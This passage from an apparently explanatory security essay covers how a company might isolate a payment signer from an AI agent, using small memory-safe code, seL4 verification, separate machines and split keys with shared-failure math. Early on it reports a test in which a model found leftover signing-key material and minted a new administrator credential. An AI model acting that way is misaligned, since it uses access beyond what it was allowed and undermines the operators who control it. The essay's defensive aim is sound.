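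So the reply works for the signer's own interface but not for a kernel the signer shares with the agent. The company must also narrow every other route to the signer, including its updates, backups and remote administration.

A separate test also supports keeping keys out of reach. A model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. If the key had been non-exportable, the model would not have found it there, although an agent with enough access might still have been able to use it.

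The reply also rests on argument rather than measurement. Sambrook and Sovio's 80 direct attacks on their session controls were scripted, and other tests mostly tried to manipulate the agent or find gaps in the policy. A more relevant test would give a leading model the signer's source code and ask it to find a way to get a forbidden signature. Any flaw the model found could be fixed, but the signer might still be insecure if the model found none, as Anderson's panel warned about hired attackers in 1972.

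### Making the signer harder to break

A smaller program usually has fewer flaws. Suppose a program has an average of d exploitable flaws per line, scattered at random over L lines. The chance that it has none is about

e^(−dL).

If code averages one flaw per 10,000 lines, a 500-line signer has about a 95% chance of having none. If the signer also needs a 50,000-line cryptographic library, the chance falls below 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the company should count the libraries and drivers as trusted code, along with the page of payment rules.

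Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. In a signer written in C, one such error in the code that reads requests could let a malformed request expose the key or run the attacker's code. A memory-safe language wouldn't stop the signer from accepting a negative amount, which is a mistake in the rules, or protect it from flaws in the kernel beneath it.

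#### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 its developers published a proof covering about 8,700 lines of C, and a computer checked every step. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled kernel and to its separation of programs from one another.

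The company could use seL4 to run the agent's entire Linux system in one compartment and the signer in another. An agent that took over its Linux kernel would still have to get past seL4. But the proof depends on several assumptions:

- The processor and memory behave as their makers describe.
- The start-up code and a small amount of low-level code, which the proof does not cover, are correct.
- Devices such as network cards cannot write to protected memory without permission.
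- Whoever sets up the system gives each compartment the right permissions.

Rowhammer attacks violate the first assumption because they change memory that should stay the same. The proof also covers only the kernel, so a signer running on it could still accept a negative amount unless somebody verified the signer too. Verifying the signer would be feasible for a rule such as T + a ≤ 2,000, but no proof can establish that the company chose the right payees.

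#### Builds and separate machines

Reproducible builds can expose tampering with the company's build machine, but not malicious code in the source. They also won't help if both builds use the same corrupted compiler, because the files will still match.

Running the signer on a separate machine probably adds the most protection against a manipulated agent, because a kernel flaw on the agent's machine no longer exposes the signer. *aiAuthZ* uses this arrangement. Operators then have another machine to update and a network connection to protect. If the same administrator password works on both machines, an agent that finds it can still reach the signer.

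A short signer written in a memory-safe language and running on a separate machine would be a sensible start for the supplier company. If the company later had to run the agent and the signer on the same hardware, it could add a verified kernel.

### When two safeguards fail together

The company could also split the payment key between two signers and require both to approve each payment. Suppose an attacker can break each signer with probability p, and the two failures are independent. Suppose also that with probability s there is a shared flaw that breaks both at once. The chance that the attacker can break both is

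s + (1 − s)p².

If p is 1% and there is no shared flaw, the chance is 0.01%. If s is just 0.1%, the chance rises to about 0.11%, and adding a third signer with the same flaw would reduce it only to about 0.10%. The company would then gain more by removing the shared flaw than by adding signers.

Secret, a blockchain network designed to keep contract data private, had this weakness. Each of the many computers running the network held the same master key in its TEE, so adding computers gave an attacker more places to steal it. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one of these computers and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the entire network's data.

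Splitting the key avoids that mistake, but the signers can still fail together. If both run on the same kind of AMD processor, a flaw like Mior could affect both. Using one AMD and one Intel processor would help against Mior but not against TEE.fail, which worked on both. The company could put the two machines in buildings run by different hosting providers, so one dishonest technician could not reach both. IPTF expects institutions to spread their keys across operators and hardware makers when the keys protect more value than a pilot would.

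If both signers run the same code, one malformed request might defeat both, even on different hardware. They might also share an administrator, an update system or a payee list. Removing these shared dependencies takes more work, and a second signer also makes payments less reliable. If each signer is independently unavailable 1% of the time, the company can't make payments about 2% of the time.

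The bank's own limits are less likely to fail along with the signers, because the bank has different software, hardware and staff.

Some flaws could affect almost every part at once. IPTF warns that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the ECDSA signatures used for many payments and those that processor makers use for attestation. Splitting an ECDSA key would not help, because the attacker could calculate the whole private key from the public key. The company can move its payment key to a quantum-resistant scheme if the bank accepts it, but for attestation it has to wait for the processor makers to switch.
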